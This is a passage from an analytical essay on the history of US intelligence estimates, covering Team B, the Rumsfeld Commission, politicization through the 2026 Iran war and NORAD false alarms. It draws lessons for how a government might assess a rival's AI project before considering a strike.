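The objectives panel was harder to staff. One candidate to lead it couldn't get leave from Kissinger's State Department, and another declined. Bush then approved Pipes, who took only two names from the CIA's list of military officers and defense scientists. His other choices included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense; Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency; and Paul Wolfowitz, a young arms control official. Pipes wanted people who understood politics as well as weapons because he believed Soviet leaders never separated the two.

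The Senate committee found that members of the advisory board took an active part in choosing the panels. Pipes denied any collusion and said he had never met a board member before he took the job. The selection was clearly biased, whoever made it. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that the organizers had "deliberately selected" members known to take a more somber view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

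Its assignment was also one-sided. The panel had to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the official analysts believed and, if so, explain why those analysts had gone wrong. When Pipes asked CIA officials whether he was to be a judge or an advocate, he understood that if he disagreed with the estimate, they wanted the strongest case he could make. His report therefore gave a president arguments but couldn't serve as a second estimate of how likely the threat was.

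### What the objectives panel argued

Team B mainly accused the official analysts of mirror imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so, Team B argued, the analysts took it for granted that Soviet leaders wanted only enough weapons to deter an attack. Team B also thought the analysts relied too much on satellite photographs and too little on Soviet history and military writings. It concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, were seeking superiority, and might pose a threat that peaked between 1980 and 1983.

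Part of this criticism was sound. In 1964 the agencies saw no reason to think that the Soviet Union wanted to match the American number of intercontinental missiles, but in 1968 they expected it to overtake the United States soon. Drafters also wrote, without citing evidence, that Soviet leaders would prefer to move money from weapons to the civilian economy. They assessed each weapon program separately, so a reader could dismiss each one without noticing how much they added up to.

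But the official estimates had erred in both directions. Team B noted that those of the 1960s had predicted new medium-range missiles too early. Team B also replaced the official assumption with an equally general one, that Soviet leaders always sought expansion. Under that assumption, almost anything they did could be part of the plan, including seeking better relations with the West.

### Missing evidence as a sign of concealment

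The clearest example concerns American missile submarines, the part of the nuclear force that was hardest for an enemy to destroy. Navies normally find submarines by sound, but Soviet scientists were also working on non-acoustic methods, such as detecting a submarine's magnetic effect or the wake it leaves at the surface. The official estimate was that the Soviet Union had little chance of finding and tracking the American submarines in the open ocean within ten years.

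Team B reasoned that destroying the submarines must be one of the Soviet Union's highest priorities. By its account, the Soviets had worked on the problem since the late 1950s, made a major commitment to non-acoustic research in the mid-1960s, and increased their spending since then. Given this effort, Team B wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand." It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some non-acoustic systems that the United States had not detected, and would deploy more.

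The simpler explanation was that the research hadn't worked. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a hidden system exists, and a 50 percent chance of detecting it if it does. Finding no sign of the system should lower the probability that it exists to 11 percent. If the Soviets could hide it perfectly, that probability would stay at 20 percent, but finding nothing could never be a reason to raise it.

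Team B had a stronger case when it argued that the official analysts were too confident, given how little they knew about the direction of Soviet research. Its proposal for a thorough review by scientists with no stake in the answer was better than its own conclusion.

The same habit appears elsewhere in the report.

| What analysts observed | Team B's interpretation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
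| No sign of a new system for finding submarines | The Soviets may have deployed one secretly | The research had failed |
| The new Backfire bomber had few tanker aircraft to refuel it and flew fairly short missions | The program was too young to reveal its purpose | The Soviets built it to attack Europe, China and ships |
| Soviet leaders backed down in confrontations with the United States | They were weaker, and would be bolder once they were stronger | They were cautious |
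| Soviet spokesmen told Westerners that nuclear war would destroy both sides | They wanted to influence foreign opinion | They believed it |

Any one of Team B's interpretations could have been right, but together they meant that almost no Soviet behavior would have counted as evidence of limited aims. The ranking rule in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) has a similar weakness when analysts suspect deception.

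Analysts could reason the same way about an AI project. A company that has spent billions on computing and released no new model for a year might have a secret one, but it might also have had a failed training run. Before treating the gap as evidence of a secret model, analysts should estimate how often ordinary projects release nothing for that long.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Team B's prediction about the Soviet Backfire bomber is the easiest to check. The agencies disagreed about whether the plane could reach the United States and return. Team B argued that the plane's range without refueling mattered little, since every Backfire seen by then could refuel in the air. Team B expected the Soviets to have built perhaps 500 of them by early 1984.

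Mitchell (2006) reports in *Team B Intelligence Coups* that the Soviets had 235 Backfire bombers in 1984, fewer than half as many as Team B had forecast. Even if that figure leaves out some aircraft that had been built but were not in service, the forecast was far too high. The error also weakened Team B's argument about Soviet intentions. Team B had reasoned that so many Backfires, together with a new shorter-range bomber, would exceed what the Soviets needed for targets in Europe and China, so some must be meant for the United States. The smaller number removed much of that supposed excess.

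Korb lists the submarine claim among the report's gross inaccuracies, but it is harder to score because Team B suggested only that a hidden system might exist. It gave no probability, and no date by which readers should expect to see one.

Korb writes that a 1989 review found that the CIA's annual estimates had substantially overstated the Soviet threat, not understated it as Team B alleged. If so, the official estimates were wrong too, and Team B added to the error by pushing them upward. Wohlstetter's charge may have been right about the 1960s but a poor guide to the 1970s, because analysts who have missed a buildup are likely to overcorrect. A government that has just been surprised by a rival's AI model should expect to be tempted to overcorrect too.

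None of this settles what Soviet leaders believed about winning a nuclear war, and Team B still has defenders on that question. *Intelligence Report of Team B*, a set of excerpts reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy in 2025, argues in its introduction that mirror imaging still distorts American assessments of adversaries.

### The confrontation, the leaks and the 1976 estimate

The teams exchanged drafts in late October and met at CIA headquarters on November 5. Howard Stoertz, who headed Team A, let junior analysts open the argument against Team B's generals, former officials and professors. Pipes recalled that a Team B member's question left one analyst speechless. Sidney Graybeal, a CIA official quoted by Mitchell, compared the meeting to a high school football team playing the Washington Redskins. Stansfield Turner, who succeeded Bush, wrote that the official analysts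 expected extreme views from the outsiders and tended to take extreme positions in self-defense.

The Boston Globe described the panel's secret work on October 20, before the teams had exchanged drafts. On December 26 a front-page story in the New York Times reported that a new CIA estimate found the Soviets seeking superiority, which set off weeks of national coverage. The Senate committee could not determine who leaked the information. Richard Lehman, a senior CIA official, blamed members of Team B. Pipes denied that anyone had evidence against them, and said he spoke to the Times only after learning that Bush and Lehman had already done so.

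Team B's effect on the estimate is also disputed. Pipes says that Team A's October draft closely resembled earlier estimates, but that by December 2, when both sides briefed the advisory board, it agreed with Team B on all essential points. In a letter to the magazine that published Pipes's account, Stoertz replied that the agencies had grown more worried each year because the Soviet buildup continued, and that the drafters had accepted some valid points without adopting the panels' views. The Senate committee also rejected a press claim that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees".

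Team B's own report partly supports Stoertz, since it quotes the 1975 estimate as already raising the question of whether Soviet leaders wanted superiority. The exercise probably sped up a change already under way.

Team B's influence on policy is harder to isolate. Pipes connects its ideas to a 1980 directive that changed American nuclear strategy and to President Reagan's military buildup. He also concedes that Team B mostly expressed doubts already spreading among experts, which means much of the policy shift might have happened without it.

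### The Senate review and Pipes's defense

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined how the two sides had worked and declined to judge which was right about the Soviet Union. It considered outside review legitimate and found that Team B had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical matters. But it concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the objectives panel's findings. The panel had also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the new estimate.

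The committee also blamed the agencies. They had monitored the panel loosely and needlessly sent junior specialists to debate famous opponents. The exercise had also cast the agencies as "doves", although their analysts held a broad range of views. The leaks did further damage by putting garbled, one-sided accounts of secret findings in the newspapers.

Three senators added separate views. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought that critics of an estimate should naturally be people who disagree with it. He argued that a similar panel in 1962 would have included people who had doubted the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate.

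Pipes made the same complaint in his 1986 defense. He argued that when a doctor diagnoses a fatal illness, the family seeks a second opinion and doesn't accuse the doctor of ill will. Team B's critics, he said, mostly asked why it had reached its conclusions and what they would lead to. He also said no official had limited the panel's scope. He compared its study of old estimates with the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which examined both the faulty booster and the management that had allowed the fault.

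He also attacked the committee's methods. One of the two staff members responsible for its report had recently retired from the CIA and relied heavily on the agency's liaison to Team B. The first draft questioned the panel's honesty, and the committee removed the personal attacks after Pipes, Nitze and Graham protested. His objection to the first draft is fair, but it doesn't rebut the finding about membership, which rests on the panel's own statement.

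Pipes and Wallop were right that accuracy matters most, but in 1978 nobody could know how many bombers the Soviet Union would have in 1984. The committee could only judge whether the process was likely to produce accurate answers, and it correctly identified the weaker panel.

The exchange between Pipes and Stoertz shows that the argument had changed little by 1986. Stoertz thought that Soviet behavior since 1977 cast doubt on the claim that Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war. Pipes, again explaining the disappearance of evidence as concealment, answered that Soviet writers boasted less about victory largely because the publicity about Team B had taught their leaders how much such boasts hurt them abroad.

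Officials inside the agencies took a more moderate view. The draft of the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977) considered whether to treat the report as "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction". Another internal CIA memo noted that there had been little demand for deep analysis of Soviet objectives and suggested a new study with outside scholars. Stoertz agreed with Pipes that later estimates were better and gave the panels some credit. He wrote that the agencies now paid more attention to Soviet doctrine and used more outside consultants, chosen from a broader range of opinion and employed as advisers rather than competitors.

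### The Rumsfeld Commission

Republicans in Congress revived the model in the 1990s, after an official estimate concluded that no hostile smaller state could threaten the United States with an intercontinental missile for at least 15 years. That finding weakened the case for a national missile defense. Congress created a commission, chaired by Rumsfeld and including Wolfowitz, to reassess the threat. Floyd Spence, a Republican who worked on its charter, called it a "Team B" approach.

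In July 1998 the commission concluded that North Korea or Iran could build such a missile within about five years of deciding to do so. Mitchell treats this as a false alarm because neither country had one by 2003, and argues that the report gave supporters of missile defense a political tool before anyone could test its forecast. But the forecast was almost impossible to refute, because outsiders could not know when, or whether, either government had made that decision. In August 1998 North Korea launched a rocket with a third stage that American analysts had not expected, which made the commission look prescient. However, North Korea did not test a missile of intercontinental range until 2017, so the official estimate was closer.

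Mitchell, who studies argument and debate, judges these exercises by six rules from the debate theorists Douglas Ehninger and Wayne Brockriede. The rules require each side to set out its view and face the strongest attack an informed opponent can make. Everyone must delay a decision until both sides have done this. An outside judge then weighs the arguments, and both sides must agree beforehand to accept the result. Team B broke these rules by bullying its opponents and, in Mitchell's view, by leaking its conclusions before the contest was over. He finds a similar pattern in a Pentagon group that searched for links between Iraq and al-Qaida in 2002. One of the group's briefing slides included the line "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence."

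Mitchell chose his cases because they went wrong, so they can't show how often competing teams fail. The technical panels of 1976 suggest that the method can work. His proposals are still sensible. Anyone who wants a new Team B should first identify a specific weakness in the official process, and the teams should commit to the rules before they start.

### Rules for a second team

The record supports five rules for any government that wants a second opinion on a rival's AI project.

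Review panels should have balanced membership. Suppose officials estimate a 55 percent probability that a project is dangerous, just below the 60 percent strike threshold in the earlier example. A panel of known pessimists then reviews the evidence and reports a threat. If such a panel would report a threat in 95 percent of dangerous cases and 80 percent of harmless ones, its report should raise the probability only to about 59 percent, and the leader should wait. A leader who mistook the panel for an independent one that is right 80 percent of the time would raise the probability to 83 percent and attack. The Senate committee recommended broadly representative panels. Alternatively, a government could follow Anderson's original suggestion and commission one team to argue that the project is dangerous and another to argue that it is harmless.

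The panel should be given questions that evidence can settle, such as how many chips a building holds or whether its power use fits one long training run. If asked whether the rival wants to dominate the world, its members will probably answer from what they already believe. Leaders still need to think about intentions, which the Senate committee considered the most important subject, and the panel can help by stating what each view predicts for the next few months. The Backfire forecast was badly wrong, but it was specific enough to be checked.

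Both teams should meet the same standards. Team B searched more than a decade of official estimates for mistakes and had no record of its own to defend. It demanded evidence for Soviet restraint but not for a hidden antisubmarine system. Each team should have the same files and the same amount of time, and send people of similar seniority to any debate. Like a red cell, each should attach probabilities to its main claims. Both also need enough time, since Team B admitted that its twelve weeks were not enough.

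Someone without a stake in the answer should act as umpire, but nobody did in 1976. Bush ran the agency under review, the advisory board had asked for the exercise because it disliked the estimates, and the Senate committee reviewed it only afterwards and did not address the substance. Before a strike, an umpire could tell the leader which facts both teams accept, where they still disagree, and what new evidence would resolve the disagreement. That would help a leader who can't judge the technical arguments, especially if one team is better at presenting them.

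Finally, the teams should keep their findings secret until the review is over. A leak would be more dangerous for AI than it was in 1976, because it could warn the rival that a strike was under discussion. Bush and the board's chairman both ordered secrecy in 1976, but there were still leaks from Team B. When the first story appeared, Pipes suggested a short official statement, but his superiors refused, and the public got its account from the newspapers instead. A government could prepare such a statement before the review begins.

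## What the record shows about analysts' independence from policymakers

The organizers of Team B chose its members for their opinions, whereas career analysts should have no stake in the answer. Since 2004, US law and internal rules have tried to protect analysts from officials who have a stake. These protections are weaker than they look, because they bind analysts more tightly than the people above them. Even when they protect an estimate's conclusions, analysts have no control over how a leader uses the estimate. The clearest recent example is the war with Iran that began in February 2026.

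### Distance or closeness

Sherman Kent, a historian who helped found American intelligence analysis after the Second World War, thought that analysts must keep their distance from policymakers to stay objective. Robert Gates, who directed the CIA in the early 1990s, warned of the opposite failure, that leaders don't read analysis because it ignores the questions they face. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee 2026) argues that good analysis needs some distance from policymakers and some closeness to them. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who briefed the vice president and worked on the National Security Council staff under Presidents Biden and Trump, borrows the scholar Mark Lowenthal's image of a semipermeable membrane, through which questions and information pass freely. The membrane breaks when analysts argue for a policy or policymakers step in to change a conclusion.

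In the hypothetical data center case, a distant team might write a long, careful report about power use when the leader needs to know whether the rival could finish its system within a month. A close team would answer that question, but it would also know that the leader had promised voters to stop the project.

### How politics gets into an estimate

Curlee cites the political scientist Joshua Rovner, who argues that politicization usually starts when a leader oversells a policy. The leader has then staked their credibility on a threat and needs the analysis to support it. Curlee describes four forms of politicization.

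| Form | How it works | Past case | What it might look like in the data center case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pressure | An official demands a different conclusion, or appoints someone who will supply it | General William Westmoreland cut estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam in 1967, over a CIA analyst's objections | An aide tells the drafters to change "may" to "will" |
| Indirect pressure | Leaders reveal the answer they want through their questions and through whom they agree to see | The Nixon and Ford administrations pressed for harsher judgments of Soviet nuclear forces | The leader asks five times about a secret project and never about a product launch |
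| Selective use | Officials leave the estimate alone and promote only the reports that suit them | Pentagon officials passed raw reports on Iraqi weapons to leaders in 2002 and 2003 | A minister quotes the intercepted "breakthrough" and keeps the hiring of sales staff secret |
| Retaliation | Officials punish analysts for earlier conclusions | The Trump administration dismissed analysts and revoked security clearances in 2025 | Analysts who doubted the last alarm lose their jobs |

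Direct pressure is the easiest kind to recognize. Curlee recalls that in Baghdad in 2005 a general sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph that showed attacks rising, and told her to print the rest for his call with the president, which she did.

Indirect pressure and retaliation lead analysts to censor themselves, which leaves no order or altered draft for an investigator to find. Suppose the second team from the earlier example, which is right 80 percent of the time, is so afraid of its superiors that it reports a threat in half the cases where it found none. If the leader initially thinks a threat is 70 percent likely, the team's report of a threat should raise that probability to only about 78 percent. A leader who doesn't know the team is afraid will raise it to 90 percent and, with a strike threshold of 80 percent, would attack when waiting was the better choice.

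Many accusations of politicization are just disagreements. Richard Betts observed that analysts and policymakers often accuse each other of politicization when they dislike the other side's conclusions. A leader who asks why analysts ruled out a product launch is doing the job properly, even if the analysts feel pressured.

### The protections

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which required agencies to use structured techniques, also created a director of national intelligence to oversee all the agencies. It requires regular reviews of their reports. The U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* bars whoever is responsible for those reviews from helping to produce any particular report, so that nobody reviews their own work.

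The detailed rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. The revised directive, *Analytic Standards* (2015), forbids judgments shaped by "the force of preference for a particular policy". Analysts must also consider alternative explanations and tell readers when agencies' judgments differ significantly. If one agency thought the data center housed a secret project and another expected a commercial launch, the leader should learn of both views and the reasons for them.

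Thomas Fingar led the analytic reforms and chaired the National Intelligence Council, which writes estimates for all the agencies, from 2005 to 2008. Fingar (2024), in *From Mandate to Results*, recalls that most of the required methods repackaged what good analysts already did. Some agencies still resisted, and one of the largest put up almost insurmountable opposition to training its new analysts alongside everyone else's.

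An analyst who thinks politics has distorted a report can go to ODNI's analytic ombuds, who can counsel, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries. Analysts at other agencies must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they believe these won't keep the complaint confidential. The ombuds works independently but reports to one of the national intelligence director's deputies. The directive gives the ombuds no power to correct a report or reinstate a dismissed analyst. Curlee objects that complaints end up with the people they may be about.

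Curlee also points out that the directive constrains analysts but not the leaders who suppress their work. In February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, retracted 19 finished reports, saying they weren't objective enough. Curlee wants Congress to write the standards into law, require a written reason for any retraction, let the ombuds report directly to the congressional intelligence committees, and require advance notice before anyone removes the ombuds. If an official removes the council's chair, she wants Congress to receive written notice and an independent review by the ombuds. She doubts that a statute could restrain an administration willing to bend the law, but these changes would at least make interference visible.

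### What surveys and reviews measure

The law requires an annual survey of intelligence officers about analytic objectivity. The survey can help spot a sudden change at one agency. Because it relies on officers' own accounts, it will miss analysts who are too frightened to answer frankly and those who yielded to pressure without noticing. The commission that investigated the Iraq estimate faced the same problem in 2005. Analysts told it that political pressure had never changed their judgments, yet the commission found that they had worked in a climate that discouraged skepticism.

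Fingar's office also surveyed the officials who read the reports. Many said they had lost some confidence in the agencies but still trusted the analysts they dealt with. That is evidence that closeness builds trust, but it doesn't show that the analysts were independent, because a leader may be very satisfied with an analyst who always agrees.

Reviewers also grade reports against Directive 203 on a rating scale. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, van Gelder (2019) questions whether this method is efficient and how it treats expertise. A report could score well on sourcing and clarity and still be wrong. None of these measures shows whether independent analysts are more accurate than analysts under pressure.

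An ombuds inquiry gives more direct evidence of politicization. In January 2021 the ombuds, Barry Zulauf, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that politics had delayed or distorted some analysis of foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found pressure from above. He also found that some analysts of China seemed reluctant to see their work support policies they disliked, a problem that rules against interference by policymakers don't solve.

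### The 2007 estimate on Iran

In 2005 the National Intelligence Council judged that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Its next estimate, whose main findings the government published in December 2007, stated with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003. President George W. Bush, who had taken a hard line on Iran, wrote in his 2010 memoir, *Decision Points*, that the estimate had tied his hands on the military side, because he didn't see how he could explain bombing the nuclear sites of a country that his own agencies believed had no active weapons program.

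The estimate therefore reached Bush and, by his own account, limited what he could do. It had this effect because it was published. If the findings had stayed secret, he could have discounted them privately, but once they were public he would have had to justify an attack despite them.

Whether the estimate was accurate depends on what counts as a "nuclear weapons program." A footnote defined the term as weapon design and secret work on uranium, excluding the enrichment Iran had declared as civilian. On that definition, the central finding has held up fairly well. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, with only scattered activity afterwards.

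Michael Rubin, a former Pentagon official, thinks the definition was a trick. He argues in the Middle East Forum's *The Intelligence Community Fails on Iran* that the council reversed its finding to keep Bush from using it to justify a policy that analysts opposed, and that it overcorrected after exaggerating Iraq's weapons. His account of the evidence is weak, since officials told the New York Times in 2007 that the agencies had obtained notes of discussions among Iranian military officers involved in the program. But enrichment is the hardest part of making a bomb, and a reader who saw only the headline could easily have missed that it was continuing.

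An estimate of an AI project could mislead in the same way. Analysts might correctly report that a rival had closed its military AI program even though its companies were still training more powerful models that the military could use later. The drafters should define "military AI program" in the first sentence and state separately what the rival could do.

Rubin complains more broadly that national estimates promote groupthink. They gain authority from the claimed agreement of 18 agencies, but some of these, such as the Coast Guard's intelligence service, have little to contribute on bunkers under Iranian mountains. He also suspects the council of choosing drafters whose policy views it already knew. The groupthink complaint is a serious objection to counting agencies, because distance from the White House does not make analysts independent of one another. If three agencies had studied the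 rival's data center and the other fifteen had accepted their conclusion, the leader would have at most three independent opinions.

### Dismissals and damage estimates in 2025

In January 2025 the White House asked the council whether Venezuela's government had sent the criminal gang Tren de Aragua into the United States. The question closely matched the wording of a 1798 law that the administration wanted to use for deportations. The council concluded that the government had not directed the gang. Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative* reports that Joe Kent, then chief of staff to the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, asked in emails for "some rewriting" so that nobody could use the assessment against Gabbard or the president. In May Gabbard fired the council's acting chair and another senior official.

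The administration said it was acting to end politicization. It had some grounds for complaint, because a CIA review had found faults, including a rushed schedule, in a 2016 assessment of Russian election interference. Curlee accepts those findings but argues that a legitimate review didn't require a criminal investigation of the agency's former director.

On June 22, 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and President Trump announced that it had "obliterated" the nuclear program. Within a day the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) produced a preliminary, low-confidence assessment without consulting the other agencies. According to press reports of the leaked document, it found that the strikes had delayed Iran's program by less than six months. It also found that they had blocked the entrances to two sites without collapsing the underground buildings, and that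 Iran had moved much of its enriched uranium beforehand. Ratcliffe replied that a historically reliable source had reported that several key facilities were destroyed and would take years to rebuild. Gabbard also said that rebuilding would probably take years.

Both assessments could have been right. Iran didn't need to rebuild all three sites to make a weapon, so restoring the buildings could take much longer than the program was delayed. Similarly, a bombed data center might take two years to replace, but the project might lose only a few weeks if the company had copied its model to another site.

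The dispute matters because pressure on analysts' estimates of the damage from one strike can make a later mistaken strike more likely. The leader needs those estimates to judge how well strikes work. In the earlier example, a strike had a 50 percent chance of stopping a real threat, and the strike threshold was 60 percent. If flattering damage reports led the leader to believe the chance was 90 percent, the threshold would fall to about 43 percent.

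The White House called the leaked assessment "flat-out wrong", the FBI opened an investigation into the leak, and the administration planned to share less intelligence with Congress. The White House also cited statements by Israel's military chief and an Iranian spokesman to support its own view of the damage. In August the administration fired the DIA's director, which Curlee attributes to the damage assessment. The firing may discourage analysts from issuing low-confidence first reports.

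### The war of 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Trump gave several reasons, including Iran's nuclear program. On March 17, Joe Kent, director of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned. Kim (2026), in *Joe Kent, top counterterrorism official, says Iran posed no imminent threat*, reports that Kent blamed the war on pressure from Israel, which Trump denied. Trump said of officials who didn't consider Iran a threat, "we don't want those people". Kent is an awkward example of independence, since he was a political appointee who had pressed analysts to rewrite an assessment a year before. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said that Kent had risked politicizing intelligence but was right about Iran.

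The next day Gabbard testified to the committee. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Gabbard tells senators Iranian regime is degraded but still intact* (2026), her written statement said that Iran had made "no efforts" to rebuild its enrichment capability after the 2025 strikes. In her spoken testimony, she left that line out and told senators that Iran was trying to recover from the damage. When asked why she had omitted it, she said time was short. She later confirmed that the written version was the agencies' assessment.

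That line survived the dismissals, so analysts could still put an unwelcome finding on paper. But it became public almost three weeks after the war began, too late to limit anyone's options as the 2007 estimate had.

The finding also didn't settle whether Iran was a threat, because it covered enrichment and the administration's case included missiles. Ratcliffe told the committee that any fair-minded assessment would have found a threat, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said his briefings had shown an imminent one. ABC News' *Gabbard doubles down on deferring to Trump* (2026) reports that Ratcliffe called Iran an "immediate threat" and pointed to a missile buildup during negotiations.

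What the president heard is harder to establish. Gabbard and Ratcliffe said that the agencies had long expected Iran to use the Strait of Hormuz as leverage, but they wouldn't say whether anyone had briefed Trump on it. In *How the National Security Council typically functions* (2026), Gregory Treverton, who chaired the National Intelligence Council under President Obama, argues that intelligence officials had no part in the decision. He notes that in 2025 the administration made the director of national intelligence an occasional member of the National Security Council and halved that council's staff to about 150. His claim about the decision is an inference from outside the administration, and Ratcliffe called the intelligence provided before the war "flawless".

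The agencies made mistakes too. Rubin writes that the CIA and DIA didn't expect Iran and its allies to fire on countries as far apart as Cyprus, Azerbaijan and Oman. Outdated intelligence also probably led American forces to hit an elementary school, killing more than 165 people, and independent estimates of a government's intentions don't correct outdated target lists.

### Who decides that a threat is imminent

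When asked whether Iran had posed an imminent nuclear threat, Gabbard said that judging imminence was "not the intelligence community's responsibility" (quoted in Treverton) and that only the president could do it. She repeated this in the House the next day, and Representative Jimmy Gomez asked why, in that case, her agencies existed.

Gabbard was partly right, because elected leaders should set the strike threshold. But calling a threat "imminent" also makes a factual claim about how likely the rival is to do something dangerous within a given time, and analysts supply that probability. Under Directive 203, analysts should address the likelihood and timing of developments and should not avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. Gabbard could have answered Gomez's question about whether Iran was weeks or months from a weapon without saying whether the war was justified.

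Officials considering a strike on an AI project should split the question in the same way. Analysts would estimate the probability that the rival will have a particular capability by a particular date, and the leader would decide what probability is high enough to act on. If the leader also sets the probability, the other safeguards have no independent estimate to correct.

Independence can protect an estimate from a leader's wishes, but it can't make the leader ask for one, read it or act on it. It also doesn't correct errors the analysts share. The 2007 estimate had more influence than the 2026 finding because it was public before the decision. Publication wouldn't suit most estimates of AI projects, however, because it could show the rival what the agencies knew. A government could instead send the estimate to the legislature's intelligence committees when it goes to the leader, so that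 somebody outside the executive knows the analysts' conclusions before any attack.

### Who would write the estimate of a rival AI project

In the United States, the National Intelligence Council would normally write the assessment of a rival's AI project, under the director of national intelligence. Jay Clayton has been director since Gabbard left in 2026. On October 4 Trump also put him in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the task force will coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States in the lead and will answer to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), the vice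 president and the treasury secretary.

Clayton, the official in charge of the estimates, now also leads the policy that they would inform. However, the announcement does not assign the task force to assess foreign projects. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reports that the task force is concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, writes that Clayton now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

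Gates's argument counts in favor of this arrangement, because policymakers will probably read an estimate from the chair of the task force. Sherman Kent would have objected to it. A task force meant to stay ahead has reasons to find a rival close behind, since a narrow lead justifies more spending and lighter rules. An analyst who reported that the rival's data center was serving shoppers would be telling Clayton that one of his policies was less urgent than he had said. The 2004 law bars reviewers of estimates from writing them, and a similar rule could bar a director with a policy role from approving estimates that might lead to a strike. The council's chair could sign those estimates instead and brief the president directly.

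The U.S. government hasn't published a formal estimate of any single foreign AI project. Defense One (2026) reports that the agencies' annual threat assessment gave AI a much larger role that year and called China "the most capable competitor", but treated AI as a factor affecting every other threat. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a bill introduced in August, would require Cabinet secretaries to submit annual reports on China's advanced AI after consulting other agencies, so policy departments would be judging the threat that their own policies address.

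The agencies will also depend on AI companies for knowledge. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memo to the President for Intelligence* (2025) proposed annual technology assessments that draw on the private sector. The think tank was founded by Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* suggests that AI developers and security agencies should share threat intelligence with each other. A June 2026 presidential memo called for deeper partnerships with the companies, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). In May, the Pentagon had agreed with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

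AI companies know more than the government about what a training run can produce, and they gain or lose depending on what officials believe. A developer that wants subsidies or light regulation benefits if officials think a Chinese competitor is only months behind, while a chip maker that wants to sell in China benefits if they think the gap is wide and stable. An analyst may hear one company's view three times, from its executives, from a former employee now in government, and from a think tank that the company's founders fund. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* includes a warning about capture by a few firms.

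Directive 203 already requires analysts to describe a source's access, motivation and possible bias, as they would for a foreign agent. An estimate of a rival's AI project should do the same for each company it relies on, listing what the company sells and what it has asked the government to do. It should also state how the probability would change if the drafters left out that company's information.

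## False alarms and the time available to check them

Second teams, challengers and independent analysts need days or weeks to work. Officers who watch for nuclear missiles have only minutes, but they caught every false alarm described below before anyone launched a weapon. Several of them could check a second set of sensors. Officials who suspect a rival's AI project would usually have more time, but nothing as reliable to check their suspicion against.

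### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

At about 3 a.m. on November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a Soviet attack with 1,400 missiles, according to National Security Archive documents. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command center and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled U.S. bombers and land-based missiles.

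The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reconstructs the night from declassified papers. American satellites could detect the heat of a launch, giving 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles from Soviet territory. Officials would need part of that time to confirm the attack and reach the president, who might then have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

NORAD's officers checked the picture on their screens against the satellites and radars that should have produced it, which showed no launches. The officers later told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the start they had thought it was very probably a false alarm. NORAD still sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board.

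The best-known version of the story comes from Robert Gates, the future CIA director. He wrote that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by phone that 250 missiles had been launched, and then in a second call that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when a third call told him it was a mistake. But notes that his military assistant, William Odom, made at the time have since raised doubts about whether he was called that night, and Brzezinski may have merged two alarms. His figures also differ from the 1,400 on the screens.

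Software that simulated an attack for a computer test had somehow entered NORAD's live display, and NORAD could not reproduce the failure. Newspapers wrongly blamed a technician for loading a training tape by mistake. NORAD's staff had asked for a separate computer for such tests, but their superiors had refused for lack of money. In March 1980 NORAD's commander reported that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition.

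Three more false alarms followed within three months. The first, on May 28, was minor. On June 3, routine messages that normally gave the number of launched missiles as 000 began to show a 2 in place of some of the zeros, so 2 and then 200 missiles appeared to be on their way from submarines. Missiles from submarines near the coast arrive much sooner than those from Soviet silos, and the warning system the United States had built for them in the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes of warning.

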